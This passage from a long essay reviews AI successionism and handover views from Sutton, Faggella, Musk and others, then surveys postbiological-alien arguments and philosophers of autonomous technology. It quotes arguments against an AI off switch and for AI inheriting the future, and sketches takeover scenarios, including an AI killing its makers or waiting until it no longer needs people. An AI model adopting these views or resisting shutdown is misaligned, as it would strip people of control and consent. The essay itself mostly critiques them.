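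AI could speed up the brain mapping and modelling that uploading requires. But designing a new mind doesn't require copying a human one, so engineers are likely to build machines more capable than people well before they can upload anyone. People who hope to join the machines would then depend on those machines, or their owners, to make it possible.

### Sutton's argument from inevitability

Richard Sutton, a University of Alberta computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on machine learning, is the most prominent defender of handing the future to AI. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that succession is inevitable.

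1. Humanity has no single authority and no agreement about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They will go on to build intelligence beyond the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The third step looks more plausible at the end of 2026 than it did a year earlier, and it may not depend on the second, because engineers have built very capable systems without understanding them in detail. The first step gives Sutton's argument less support than it needs. People can agree to prohibit one thing without agreeing on how to run the world, and biologists have largely done so with mirror bacteria. But such agreement may be harder to reach on AI, because the expected profits are much larger.

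The fourth step depends on how wide the gap in intelligence is, because humans have power over chimpanzees but physicists do not have power over presidents. It also concerns only power, and the four steps do not require humans to die out. Sutton's conclusion is broader than AI successionism as Torres describes it, because Sutton counts augmented humans among the possible successors.

Sutton also thinks that people should welcome the change. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: stars, which formed from dust, then planets, then life, and now designed beings. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Designed minds would understand themselves and build other minds deliberately, and might not replicate at all.

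Sutton's argument is one of the few successionist arguments that cover organisms in general, but it contrasts copying with design, and the two go together. Software is easier to copy than anything alive, and earlier in the same interview Sutton wondered whether an AI should spend its computing power on copies of itself. Machines that designed their successors would still pass on designs with variations, so selection would still act on them.

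### Children with an off switch

Like Moravec and Minsky, Sutton compares AIs to children. He told David A. Price, who wrote a Wall Street Journal essay on such views, that parents would not want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing (Landymore discusses the essay in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*). When Price asked whether he could accept AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA" (Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes the exchange). He had earlier told Jacobin for *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". He thinks we can choose whether to see AIs as offspring and be proud of them or as strangers and be horrified.

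Patel answered that calling future beings our descendants doesn't make it safe to give them power. He argued that Nazis were human too, and nobody would calmly hand the world to a generation of them. He suggested that people should at least try to give AI good values, as parents do with their children. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but agreed that any change should be voluntary.

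The comparison with children also justifies more control than Sutton wants. Parents can't switch off a child, but societies imprison children who grow up to attack people. Parents accept little influence over what a child becomes partly because they didn't design the child, whereas a company that builds an AI chooses its training and can test it before release.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, argues more from value than from inevitability. He wants people to build a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and valuable that they would want it, rather than humanity, to rule the future.

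Faggella argues that few people wish evolution had stopped at sea snails, because later animals gained richer experience and more ways of acting on the world. He calls this growing range of powers "potentia", a word he takes from Spinoza. He sees no reason why the growth should end with humans, and once called "dumb apes forever" a "dumbass ending for earth life". He expects minds that stand "above man as man is above rodents", a phrase quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025). If such minds would be worth more than we are, he concludes, the proper goal of AI research is to create them, and keeping humans in charge forever would be a mistake.

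Faggella thinks an AI would be a worthy successor only if it were conscious and kept expanding its powers, and he has called for international coordination so that companies don't race to build an unworthy one. Michael Levin, a biologist known for his work on xenobots, similarly urges people to ask "what kind of beings deserve to inherit the future", a line collected by Extinction Bounties, a website hostile to such views.

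The comparison with snails shows that new kinds of mind can add value, but not that they should replace the old ones, and snails still exist. There is also room for both. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that could use the rest would gain almost nothing by taking Earth's share. Conflict arises only in the early period, when machines have few resources beyond Earth, or if they value even the smallest gain above everything that already lives here.

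### Musk's bootloader

In 2014 Elon Musk wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed. On 5 October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

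Musk's post appalled critics. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who took the post to mean that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to people afterwards, and IBTimes UK (2026), in *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader…*, notes that he was still warning about the risks of AI.

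Musk partly explained himself in an interview released on 1 December. According to a Chinese digest, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he expects machine intelligence to exceed all biological intelligence millions of times over and thinks humans may be its bootloader. But he also said that he was still on "team human" and hoped superintelligence would look after people. He recalled that Google co-founder Larry Page once called him a speciesist for worrying about human survival, and said this dispute led him to help found OpenAI. Musk therefore seems to expect machines to dominate without wanting humans to die out. "Bootloader" describes this position badly because the term doesn't imply that humans would be looked after.

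### How many people agree

In the best-known survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The survey did not include a question about who would welcome replacement, and these estimates measure only what researchers expect, since someone who considers extinction likely may be working to prevent it.

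The rest of the evidence is anecdote or guesswork. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) writes that she has heard people in San Francisco say human extinction would be acceptable if something better followed, but she thinks this view is uncommon. Faggella seems to agree that it is uncommon. At an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors, he told a former congressman who wanted AI to remain a tool that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

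Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites a much larger figure, Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports "handover". The estimate is one observer's impression, and it concerns people who would let AI govern while humans live on.

### Goodness, consciousness and consent

Even if succession were inevitable, that wouldn't make it good. Death is inevitable, and people still try to delay it. Sutton has also said that people "should not resist" succession, according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, but this advice only matters if resistance could change something. Inevitability would also conflict with his wish for voluntary change, because nobody could refuse it.

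The successors might also feel nothing, as in Bostrom's scenario of uploads that hand over their thinking to software. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he called such a civilisation "a Disneyland without children". Faggella requires his successor to be conscious, but no agreed test could show that it was. Behaviour is poor evidence of consciousness in a system that learned to talk from human writing. In October 2026 Musk wrote that it was wrong to be cruel to something that "believes it is experiencing pain" (Novak 2026, *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans*). That may be a sensible rule for treating machines, but it would be a reckless basis for replacing people with them, because a machine might represent itself as being in pain without feeling any.

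Successionists can reply that nobody can prove other humans are conscious either, and that refusing to credit a machine because it is made of silicon is prejudice. They may be right about prejudice, but humans share an ancestry and the same kind of nervous system, which gives each of us some reason to think that others feel as we do. Machines have neither. Stepping aside by mistake would also be worse than waiting by mistake. If people wait and the machines turn out to be conscious, the machines can still have most of the future, but if people step aside for machines that feel nothing, there may be nobody conscious left.

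Another objection is that people wouldn't consent to being replaced. Torres writes that of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth, roughly 8.3 billion don't want digital beings to take over. The figure is rhetorical, but replacement would surely lose any fair vote. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Jacobin that people like Sutton and Page wanted to play "dice with humanity's future", and that this should be a crime. Kulveit argues that since most people want their children to inherit the world, successionists could get their way only by force or trickery.

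Sutton answers that most people have never had much say over who controls states or nuclear weapons, and that humans should not feel entitled to the future just because they got here first. The first point is a grievance that people usually take as a reason for more democracy. The second has some force against anyone who wants to dictate the next million years, but much less against someone who merely objects to being killed.

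Another reply is that if trillions of happy machines could exist, perhaps eight billion living people should not be able to veto them. But this also gives successionists a reason to be patient. Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for someone who wants the future to contain as much value as possible, cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. On their own assumptions, then, successionists could take a few centuries to find out what consciousness is and ask people what they want.

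### Could both kinds live side by side?

Many people who hope to become digital say that those who prefer to stay biological could do so. Torres considers this totally implausible, because biological humans would be useless to far cleverer beings and would keep using land and energy that those beings could use for other purposes. Torres therefore expects biological humans to last only briefly, and counts people who want a posthuman future as, in effect, supporters of human extinction. Torres concedes that some of them, such as Amodei, would probably never call for it.

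Torres is right that good intentions at the start guarantee little. Digital people could copy themselves, and those who copied fastest would need the most electricity. They would have as much reason as any company to bid against wheat growers for land for solar panels, as described in the last section.

But biological humans could be useless to uploads, and in their way, and still survive. Horses survived after machines took over their work, and governments keep national parks on land that miners would like to have. Uploads would also begin with human memories, and many would have parents or friends who had stayed biological. They might protect Earth for the same reasons that people protect an old town centre. Lasting protection would depend on restraining the minority of uploads who wanted the land. Torres has shown that coexistence needs enforcement, but not that it must collapse.

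### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit, whose work on gradual disempowerment the last section described, asks in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* why anyone finds human replacement attractive. He treats successionism as a set of memes that spread because they relieve mental discomfort. People who build AI know the arguments that it could end badly, yet want to see themselves as good. They may also grieve at becoming obsolete, and they have learned to associate technology with progress. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir removes all these tensions, because the builders can then see themselves as heroes and regard human replacement as an achievement.

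Such a story can draw on existing ideas. Kulveit lists contempt for human failings, the extension of moral concern to new groups, the image of AIs as humanity's children, and claims to know where history is going. Effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, adds an appeal to thermodynamics. Chatbots may spread milder versions of the story, such as talk of partnership between humans and AI.

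A commenter objected that almost the same essay could be written about fear of AI, and that explaining opponents' psychology before answering their arguments is bad form. Kulveit accepted that he should have used several ideologies as examples. His account doesn't establish whether successionism is true, as he acknowledges, and comforting beliefs are sometimes correct. If the account is right, successionism should be more common among people who work closer to advanced AI, which a survey could test.

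### Handing over control

In late 2026 a dispute about "handover", in which humanity survives but lets AI decide its future, drew more attention than the one about replacement. *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (Parekh, 2026) lists five versions that the blogger Scott Alexander had described, including a "Night Watchman", a "Parliament of Angels" and "God". In the "God" version, people who had satisfied themselves that an AI was benevolent would ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". According to Teslo, Alexander seems to favour this version. She objects that people would live comfortably in a civilisation they no longer direct, where democracy would mean little.

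Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry had reached a "silent consensus" that machines would end up in charge. He said the consensus rested on a shared feeling that this outcome was inevitable, not on agreement that it was good (The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026)). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei also rejected handing control to machines, though Williams considers this hard to reconcile with his earlier writing and with what other leaders at Anthropic have said.

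In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that any of the companies has a workable alternative to handover. He thinks every plan for building superintelligence and keeping people in charge is either worse than handover or too unstable to last, so the remaining option is not to build it.

In a handover, humans would lose control but would not be replaced, as they would be in succession. Supporters of handover mostly want it because they expect a wise AI to take better care of people than people do. Still, the "God" version does not rule out replacement, because an AI free to arrange the world as it saw fit could come to agree with Faggella that AI should succeed humanity.

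### Could a few people decide for everything alive?

Sutton's four steps concern intelligence and power, which organisms such as oaks and bacteria never had. Most organisms would have very little value on Faggella's scale. A successor that shared this scale would have no strong reason to protect them, and its only reason to remove them would be to use their land and energy.

Uploading could even be good for wild species at first, since software doesn't eat. Restrepo's figures put the brain at no less than 10¹⁶ operations a second. AI chips of the mid-2020s manage roughly 10¹² operations per joule, so an upload would need at least

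10¹⁶ / 10¹² = 10,000 watts.

Eight billion uploads would then use 80 terawatts, about four times the world's present power use. Solar panels producing 37 watts per square metre would have to cover about 2.2 million square kilometres to supply this, less than a twentieth of today's farmland. Most of the farmland could return to forest and grassland.

The danger is that uploads could copy themselves. Covering all the land with solar panels would yield about 6,000 terawatts, enough for 600 billion uploads. Eight billion uploads would reach that number after little more than six doublings. If only one person in a thousand uploaded, the initial eight million would need about sixteen. At one doubling a year, uploads of just 0.1% of humanity would take the land from everyone else, and from nearly every other organism on it, only ten years later than if everyone had uploaded. More efficient chips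 would allow more uploads on the same land, but each halving of the power they used would delay this result by only one doubling.

The same arithmetic applies to designed successors, which could start from a single company. The journalist Jasmine Sun, in an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi summarises, points out that very few people can build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs may matter for everyone. A small group could therefore start the process, but it could not finish alone. Sixteen doublings would require chips, mines and a great deal of other people's land, and for most of that time the rest of humanity would still own the land and control the police. After eight doublings, the uploads would be using about 20 terawatts, as much as the whole world uses now, and everyone would notice them. Other people could still refuse to sell them land or power, unless they had already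 handed those decisions to machines.

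## Space and deep time: is machine life the usual end of civilisations?

Sutton thinks succession is inevitable on Earth, and several astronomers and philosophers suspect it has already happened on other planets. If most long-lived civilisations had turned into machines, we would have reason to expect the same here. Nobody has found another civilisation, so the argument depends on reasoning about time and culture, and on what astronomers have failed to find with telescopes.

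### Dick's intelligence principle

The historian of astronomy Steven Dick gave the fullest version of the argument in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003). He argued from three premises that we may live in a "postbiological universe", where most intelligent beings are artificial products of culture.

1. Other civilisations could be extremely old. Stars like the Sun existed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence takes five billion years to evolve, as it roughly did on Earth, the oldest civilisations could have begun 7.5 billion years ago.
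2. Civilisations can last. The only known one has used radio for little more than a century, but Dick thought that typical lifetimes were probably much longer.
3. Culture changes much faster than bodies do, and in the long run it produces something beyond biological intelligence.

Dick supported the third premise with what he called the intelligence principle, the idea that culture evolves mainly through the drive to maintain and increase knowledge and intelligence, and that societies will increase intelligence whenever they find a way. A society that declined would risk losing to competitors, including its own machines. Dick expected a civilisation to become postbiological within about 1,000 years of inventing computers. If it then lasted a billion years, it would be biological for only a millionth of its history, so only one civilisation in a million would be biological at any given time.

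That figure assumes that every lasting civilisation makes the change. If one in ten refused and survived just as long, about one in ten would be biological, or 100,000 times Dick's figure. Dick could reply that civilisations that refuse don't survive, but this is true only if they have rivals, and a civilisation that agreed on limits and enforced them might have none.

Dick admitted that nobody has a theory of cultural evolution that can predict even our own future. In *Have Aliens Evolved Into Intelligent Machines?*, a book excerpt published by The Daily Beast, the writer Jaime Green objects that Dick treats technological progress as the whole of cultural evolution. A society could also develop its arts or learn to look after its members better.

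His conclusion also concerns only intelligent life, so a postbiological universe could still be full of forests and bacteria.

### Rees, Shostak and Schneider

The astrophysicist Martin Rees makes a similar argument, based on how briefly organic intelligence might last. In The Conversation's *Why extraterrestrial intelligence is more likely to be artificial than biological*, he suggests that machines may overtake humans within one or two centuries and then keep evolving for billions of years. If we detected another civilisation, it would be unlikely to still be in its short organic phase. *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, which he wrote with Mario Livio for Scientific American, adds that chemistry limits the size and processing power of living brains but not electronic ones.

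Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute, which searches for extraterrestrial intelligence, points to the short gap between radio and computers. "By 1900 you had radio; by 1945 you had computers," he says in Popular Science's *Our first contact with aliens might be with their robots*. He concludes that astronomers should spend less time searching planets like Earth. *SETI may be looking in the wrong places* (2010) reports his suggestion that they look near young, hot stars and the centres of galaxies, where machines would have plenty of energy and matter.

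The philosopher Susan Schneider calls the same gap the "short window observation" in Gizmodo's *If We Ever Meet Aliens, They'll Probably Be Robots*. She also asks whether such beings would have experiences. In *Alien Minds* (2009) she thought they probably would, but she took the opposite possibility more seriously in a later essay, *It May Not Feel Like Anything to Be an Alien*.

Rees, Shostak and Schneider agree with Dick, but this adds little evidence because all four extrapolate from Earth, where the transition hasn't happened. The 45-year gap is from radio to computers that people build and repair, not to machines that could carry on without people.

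The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf is more cautious. He told Green that biological intelligence might be "a fleeting thing" and that it made more sense to imagine machine intelligence lasting for millions of years. But he thought a machine era was only one path life could take, and not inevitable for humans or anyone else.

### Why machines suit space

Machines have large advantages away from Earth. Cosmic rays damage living tissue, and a ship between the stars has no thick atmosphere to block them. At Voyager 1's speed of about 17 kilometres a second, reaching the nearest star would take some 75,000 years. Scharf considers biology too vulnerable to radiation and to such long journeys. A machine could switch itself off on the way, and it needs no air, water or food. It can also work in a vacuum and, as Dick notes, tolerate a wider range of temperatures and accelerations.

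But radiation damages electronics too. Tolley (2020), in *Distinguishing Between Biological and Machine Civilization Techno-signatures*, points out that probes near Jupiter's inner moons need radiation-hardened chips. In less than fifty years, Voyager's engineers have had to turn off most of its instruments because its power supply is running down. A machine that settled another planetary system would have to repair itself for millennia and then make all its parts from local rock. No factory on Earth has achieved this full closure, and the machine would have nobody nearby to send missing components.

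If machines achieved this, they might have less reason to compete for Earth. Tolley expects robots to build their own colonies in space and does not expect them to displace people on Earth in the foreseeable future. Dick could therefore be right about the universe even if machines never displaced biological life on Earth.

### How long plants have left

Biological life on Earth cannot last forever, because the Sun is slowly getting brighter. As the Sun turns hydrogen into helium, its core contracts and fusion speeds up. The Sun will be about 9% brighter than it is now in a billion years and 20% brighter in two billion.

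The extra warmth should speed up weathering, in which rainwater and carbon dioxide react with rock and the carbon ends up on the sea floor. This cools the planet but also removes the carbon dioxide that plants need. Plants will eventually either starve or overheat, depending on how strongly weathering responds to temperature.

In 1982 James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that plants would survive only another 100 million years, because carbon dioxide would then fall below the roughly 150 parts per million that most species need. Ken Caldeira and James Kasting raised the estimate to 900 million years in 1992 by including plants such as maize, which they thought could survive on 10 parts per million. Most later estimates are also close to a billion years.

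*Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) argued that weathering is less sensitive to temperature than these studies had assumed. In that case, enough carbon dioxide remains for plants, and heat kills them when the average temperature reaches 50 °C or, at most, 65 °C. The higher limit comes from a grass that survives in geothermally heated soil with the help of a virus-infected fungus. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) used a three-dimensional climate model to calculate both extremes.

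| Estimate | Years until plants die out | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelock and Whitfield | 0.1 billion | Too little carbon dioxide |
| Caldeira and Kasting | 0.9 billion | Too little carbon dioxide |
| Graham and colleagues | 1.6 to 1.86 billion | Heat |
| Haqq-Misra and Wolf, strong weathering | 1.35 to 1.84 billion | Too little carbon dioxide |
| Haqq-Misra and Wolf, weak weathering | 1.68 to 1.87 billion | Heat |

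The newer figures are uncertain. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, found that strong weathering on the sea floor could bring the end forward by about 300 million years. Very large swings in volcanic activity could have a greater effect. In the most extreme set of simulations, 84% of the runs ended within 800 million years, but Zhu and colleagues still think more than a billion years probably remain. In another climate model, a runaway greenhouse begins after 1.1 billion years and evaporates the oceans. Some microbes might survive at high altitudes and near the poles for up to 2.8 billion years.

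If the Sun killed off plants, this would not be displacement, since nothing synthetic would have taken their place. Machines that stayed on Earth would eventually be at risk too. Once the oceans had gone, the surface could become as hot as that of Venus, about 460 °C, and ordinary electronics would fail.

Any life that can leave Earth or protect it could outlast the deadline, whatever it is made of. Blocking about 8% of sunlight would offset the first billion years of the Sun's brightening. Haqq-Misra and Wolf mention sunshades, moving Earth's orbit and removing material from the Sun. They also cite research that found no theoretical obstacle to photosynthetic life adapting to open space, and an experiment that used common biological materials to grow green algae in a Mars-like atmosphere. Organisms may therefore need technology to survive over several billion years, but machines don't have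 to replace them.

Even 1.1 billion years is thousands of times longer than our species has existed. If industry or AI displaces organisms, it will almost certainly do so long before the Sun would kill them.

### The silence of the sky

Machine civilisations that expanded should be easy to notice. At 1% of the speed of light, self-reproducing probes could cross our galaxy in about ten million years, plus the time spent building more probes at each stop. The galaxy has existed for roughly a thousand times that long. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was, a puzzle now known as the Fermi paradox.

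Long-lived machines make the puzzle worse. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying the rate at which they appear by how long they last. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, uses optimistic values that amount to one new civilisation per century, so

number of civilisations ≈ 0.01 × lifetime in years.

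A lifetime of 1,000 years gives ten civilisations. If machines extended it to a billion years, there would be ten million, or about one for every 20,000 stars.

Astronomers have searched for advanced civilisations by looking for their waste heat. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that such a civilisation might surround its star with energy collectors, now called a Dyson sphere. The collectors would have to release the energy as heat after using it, so they would glow in the infrared.

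Roger Griffith and colleagues examined about 100,000 galaxies in 2015. They found none where a civilisation could have been turning more than 85% of the starlight into infrared. Fifty gave off enough infrared for the share to be above 50%, but dust heated by newborn stars can produce the same infrared.

In 2022 Matías Suazo and colleagues checked about 270,000 stars within 330 light years and concluded that at most one in 50,000 could have a nearly complete Dyson sphere at around room temperature. A larger search in 2024 covered five million stars, also looked for partial spheres, and found seven candidates, all small red stars.

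Tongtian Ren, Garrett and Andrew Siemion found radio sources close to three of the seven candidates, which suggests that dusty galaxies far behind the stars supply the extra infrared. Sharper radio images later showed that one of these sources is a galaxy with an active black hole at its centre. Such galaxies are common enough to explain all seven.

These results count against the most ambitious version of the postbiological universe. Garrett's optimistic values give one civilisation per 20,000 stars, or about 13 in Suazo's nearby sample. Suazo's limit allows no more than five nearly complete Dyson spheres, so if Garrett's values are right, most machine civilisations can't be enclosing even their own stars.

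But the surveys provide almost no evidence about what happens on planets. Binder's 6,000 terawatts, which would require solar panels on all of Earth's land, is about one 60-billionth of the Sun's output. None of these searches would detect machines that covered every continent and starved nearly everything living there.

Rees and Livio argue in Scientific American that machines might also escape notice by living quiet, contemplative lives. In their view, natural selection will not shape posthuman evolution, so electronic beings need not be aggressive or expansionist. Rees adds that they might move far from any star, because thinking is easier at low temperatures. A single civilisation might well live like this, but selection would act on any machines that copied themselves with variation, unless something suppressed it. If ten million civilisations existed, all of them would have to stay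 quiet to escape notice, since a single one that kept expanding could fill the galaxy.

### Does AI end civilisations early?

Garrett proposes that nearly all civilisations end before they can spread. He thinks AI could be the barrier that stops them, which writers on the Fermi paradox call a great filter. Software improves quickly, while settling other planets is slow and expensive, so a civilisation would face the dangers of superintelligent AI while it still lived on one planet. Rival states might give AI control of their weapons and end up in a nuclear war by accident, or an AI might decide that its makers used too much energy and space, and release a deadly virus. If civilisations typically lasted only 100 to 200 years after inventing radio, Garrett's equation would give just one or two civilisations in the galaxy at a time.

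Of Garrett's two disasters, a nuclear war could destroy both the people and the machines, but an AI that deliberately killed its makers would outlive them. Garrett says that a postbiological civilisation would be especially well adapted to space and could spread through the galaxy. AI can therefore explain the silence only if the machines die out too.

Machine civilisations might die out if they killed their makers too soon. A superintelligence that still relied on human technicians and chip factories would fail once its spare parts ran out. But this could explain an absence of machine civilisations only if AIs made the same mistake, or lost everything in a war, on nearly every planet where they arose. A cleverer or more patient AI would wait until it could do without people.

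The silence also doesn't require a filter of this kind. Garrett notes that biologists put the chances of life and intelligence arising many orders of magnitude lower. On those estimates, we could easily be alone in the galaxy even if civilisations lasted for billions of years.

### Gaia as Solaris

An even stranger explanation is that most biospheres prevent civilisations from developing. *Gaia as Solaris* (Janković, Katić and Ćirković, 2022) suggests that life on many planets might become so closely integrated that it works like one organism and eliminates disruptive species such as humans, which would make Earth an exception. The title refers to Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, in which a planet's ocean seems to be a single living thing.

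Janković and colleagues propose that biospheres undergo selection through survival. Those that tend to produce disruptive species would die out sooner, so after billions of years, most of the remaining biospheres would be good at preventing such species. The usual objection, which goes back to Richard Dawkins, is that a species that takes more than its share gains an immediate advantage, whatever this does to the planet later. Janković and colleagues reply that biospheres without such species may avoid extinction for longer, and that species may be able to break away only during a limited period.

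This could explain why a stable biosphere lasts, but not what would stop a clever animal from learning to make fire. Earth's history also gives reason for doubt, since the microbes that first filled the air with oxygen poisoned many other organisms and flourished. Janković and colleagues say in a footnote that they still firmly hold the opposite view, that technological intelligence is a natural extension of a biosphere, so their paper is best read as a thought experiment. They also suggest that technology might lead to a similarly integrated planet, and the philosopher Lukáš Likavčan likewise argues that technospheres that last will merge with their biospheres.

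If the thought experiment were right, organisms would usually keep their planets and synthetic life would rarely begin, which is the reverse of the future Dick described.

### What one planet can tell us

Scientists have tried to learn how rare intelligence is from Earth alone. The physicist Brandon Carter assumed that intelligence requires several very unlikely evolutionary steps. On the few planets where they all happen in time, the average time left after the last one is

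total habitable time / (number of steps + 1).

Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth. Graham and colleagues note that a longer future for the biosphere implies fewer hard steps along the way. Carter's model gives four or five if plants have one billion years left, but two or three if they have 1.86 billion. Zhu and colleagues list several critics who question the model itself. The estimate is a poor guide to how often intelligence arises elsewhere in the galaxy, because revising the chemistry of weathering can nearly halve it.

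Selection effects weaken the evidence further. Living observers can only exist on a planet where organisms have survived so far, whether machines usually displace organisms or never do. If expanding machines had dismantled Earth a billion years ago, nobody would be here to notice, so their absence from our neighbourhood is weaker evidence than it seems. The distant galaxies Griffith studied are better evidence, because humans could have evolved here regardless of what happened in those galaxies.

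We know of only one origin of life, and we don't know the fate of any technological civilisation because the only known example still exists.

A discovery could change this, but astronomers couldn't tell from a radio signal alone whether organisms or machines had sent it. Tolley argues that the most convincing sign of a machine civilisation would be technology on a planet with no trace of life. Even then, the machines might belong to organisms living somewhere else, or be relics of a civilisation that had died out. If astronomers could rule out both, they would know that synthetic life can last without organisms, which no evidence from Earth can yet show. They still wouldn't know whether it had displaced the organisms that built it or had moved to a planet where nothing lived.

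## Technology as its own agent: Lyotard, Land and accelerationism

Dick expected civilisations to become postbiological because societies want more intelligence. Several philosophers and cultural theorists argue instead that technology, or the capital behind it, develops by its own logic, regardless of what people want. If they are right, replacement would depend little on whether anyone chooses it. Their writing is difficult and sometimes deliberately wild, but they make a causal claim close to the one Critch later made about competing companies.

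### Marx's automaton

In *The Fragment on Machines*, a passage from his 1858 notebooks, Marx described how the factory reverses the relation between worker and tool. A craftsman animates a tool with his own skill, but in an automatic factory the machine has the skill, and it consumes coal as the worker consumes food. The workers become its "conscious linkages", watching over it and preventing interruptions.

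Marx blamed capital, meaning wealth that its owners invest to gain more, rather than the machines themselves. He insisted that machinery would still be useful if it stopped being capital, so workers could run the same machines for themselves. He also wrote that nature builds no locomotives or telegraphs, which are "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand". He expected capital to undermine itself, because it keeps reducing the labour that production needs while still measuring wealth in labour time. He thought people would then supervise production for a few hours a day and have the rest of the day free.

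In Marx's account, the power that workers face in the machine belongs to its owners. But competition also forces owners to mechanise, and later writers built on this point. If no owner can stop mechanising, there may be nobody in control of the process.

### Machines as a lineage

The philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari moved the discussion from factories to matter itself. In *1227*, a chapter of *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), they introduced the "machinic phylum", using the biological term for a major branch of the tree of life. They defined it as matter, natural or artificial, in movement and variation. They meant that materials have tendencies of their own, such as the way fibres run through wood, and that a craftsman succeeds by following them. Inventions that exploit the same tendencies form a lineage. For example, the steel sabre, which smiths cast from molten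 metal, descends from the knife, while the forged iron sword descends from the dagger.

Deleuze and Guattari thought metalworkers had discovered a "nonorganic life" in matter. This is a very weak sense of "life", since an ingot neither maintains nor reproduces itself. The idea blurs the boundary between organisms and machines, but it doesn't imply that machines have a goal or any advantage over organisms. They also held that particular combinations of tools, people and customs determine what is taken from the flow of matter, so steel doesn't become a sabre by itself.

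In *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991), Manuel DeLanda told the story of the phylum through an imagined robot historian tracing its own ancestry. The robot would care less about generals and inventors than about how machines came together, and it would notice that armies had resembled first clockwork, then motors, then networks, as listed in *Manuel DeLanda*, an outline of the book. It would regard people as "industrious insects pollinating an independent species of machine-flower", a line quoted in The Public Domain Review's *Some Remarks on the Legacy of Madame Francine Descartes*. This is Butler's comparison with bees and clover, but DeLanda added that the machine-flower lacked reproductive organs only "during a segment of its evolution", so machines would eventually reproduce without people.

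Telling the history from a robot's point of view doesn't change its causes, though. A historian of wheat could write that wheat recruited farmers to carry it across the continents, but wheat would still die out in most fields without them. Imagining a robot historian assumes that robots have learned to do without people, which is the point in dispute. Street Tech's review, *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, calls the scenario chilling but also reports that DeLanda thought the same developments could lead to a partnership between people and computers.

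### Lyotard and the death of the Sun

The French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard wrote about where technology might lead. *The Inhuman* (Lyotard, 1991) includes a dialogue, "Can Thought Go On Without a Body?", between two speakers called He and She.

Lyotard argues from the death of the Sun, which will destroy the Earth in about 4.5 billion years. Unlike any other death, he says, it will leave nobody to think about it. He holds that thought depends on the body as software depends on hardware, and that the human body works only on Earth. The one serious task, in his view, is therefore to build hardware that can run thought on energy found anywhere in space. He claims that all research, from dietetics to particle physics, already serves this task, whatever the researchers believe they are doing.

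This fails as an account of why research happens. Dieticians get funding because people want to be healthy, and an event billions of years away can influence a budget only if someone setting the budget thinks about it. The deadline is also too late for most biological life, since the brightening Sun will probably kill off plants more than two billion years earlier.

Lyotard didn't believe it either. In his introduction he refuses to adopt the hypothesis, and says technological development has no purpose, though the lifespan of the Sun limits it. Woodward (2012), in *The End of Time*, explains that Lyotard presented the story as told by "the system" of technology and capitalism, and made it as strong as possible to resist it. *Lyotard's Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe* instead finds in the fable an "inevitable disinheritance of the Human", which is closer to what He says than to what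 Lyotard thought.

The other speaker grants that technology continues a process older than humanity, and that people carry it forward without directing it, but she doubts that the result would still think. The first speaker has already admitted an objection from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, that people grasp a situation as the eye takes in a scene, tolerating vagueness, while computers combine symbols by binary rules. She adds that thinking hurts, because it means letting go of what one knows and waiting for something that has no shape yet. A machine at ease with its memory would have no reason to start. She argues that people also think because they desire, and she traces desire to sexual difference, which leaves everyone with a sense of lacking something that no amount of information can supply. On her account, machines would need bodies that could suffer and desire in order to think.

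Dreyfus's objection is out of date, because language models run on binary hardware and cope well with vague and ambiguous sentences. Her own argument works better as an account of what might be lost than as a reason the machines can't be built. A machine can start work because somebody gave it a task, and it can compete for land and electricity without suffering. Neither speaker says much about other organisms, which would still be left behind to burn if a spaceship carried human thought away perfectly preserved.

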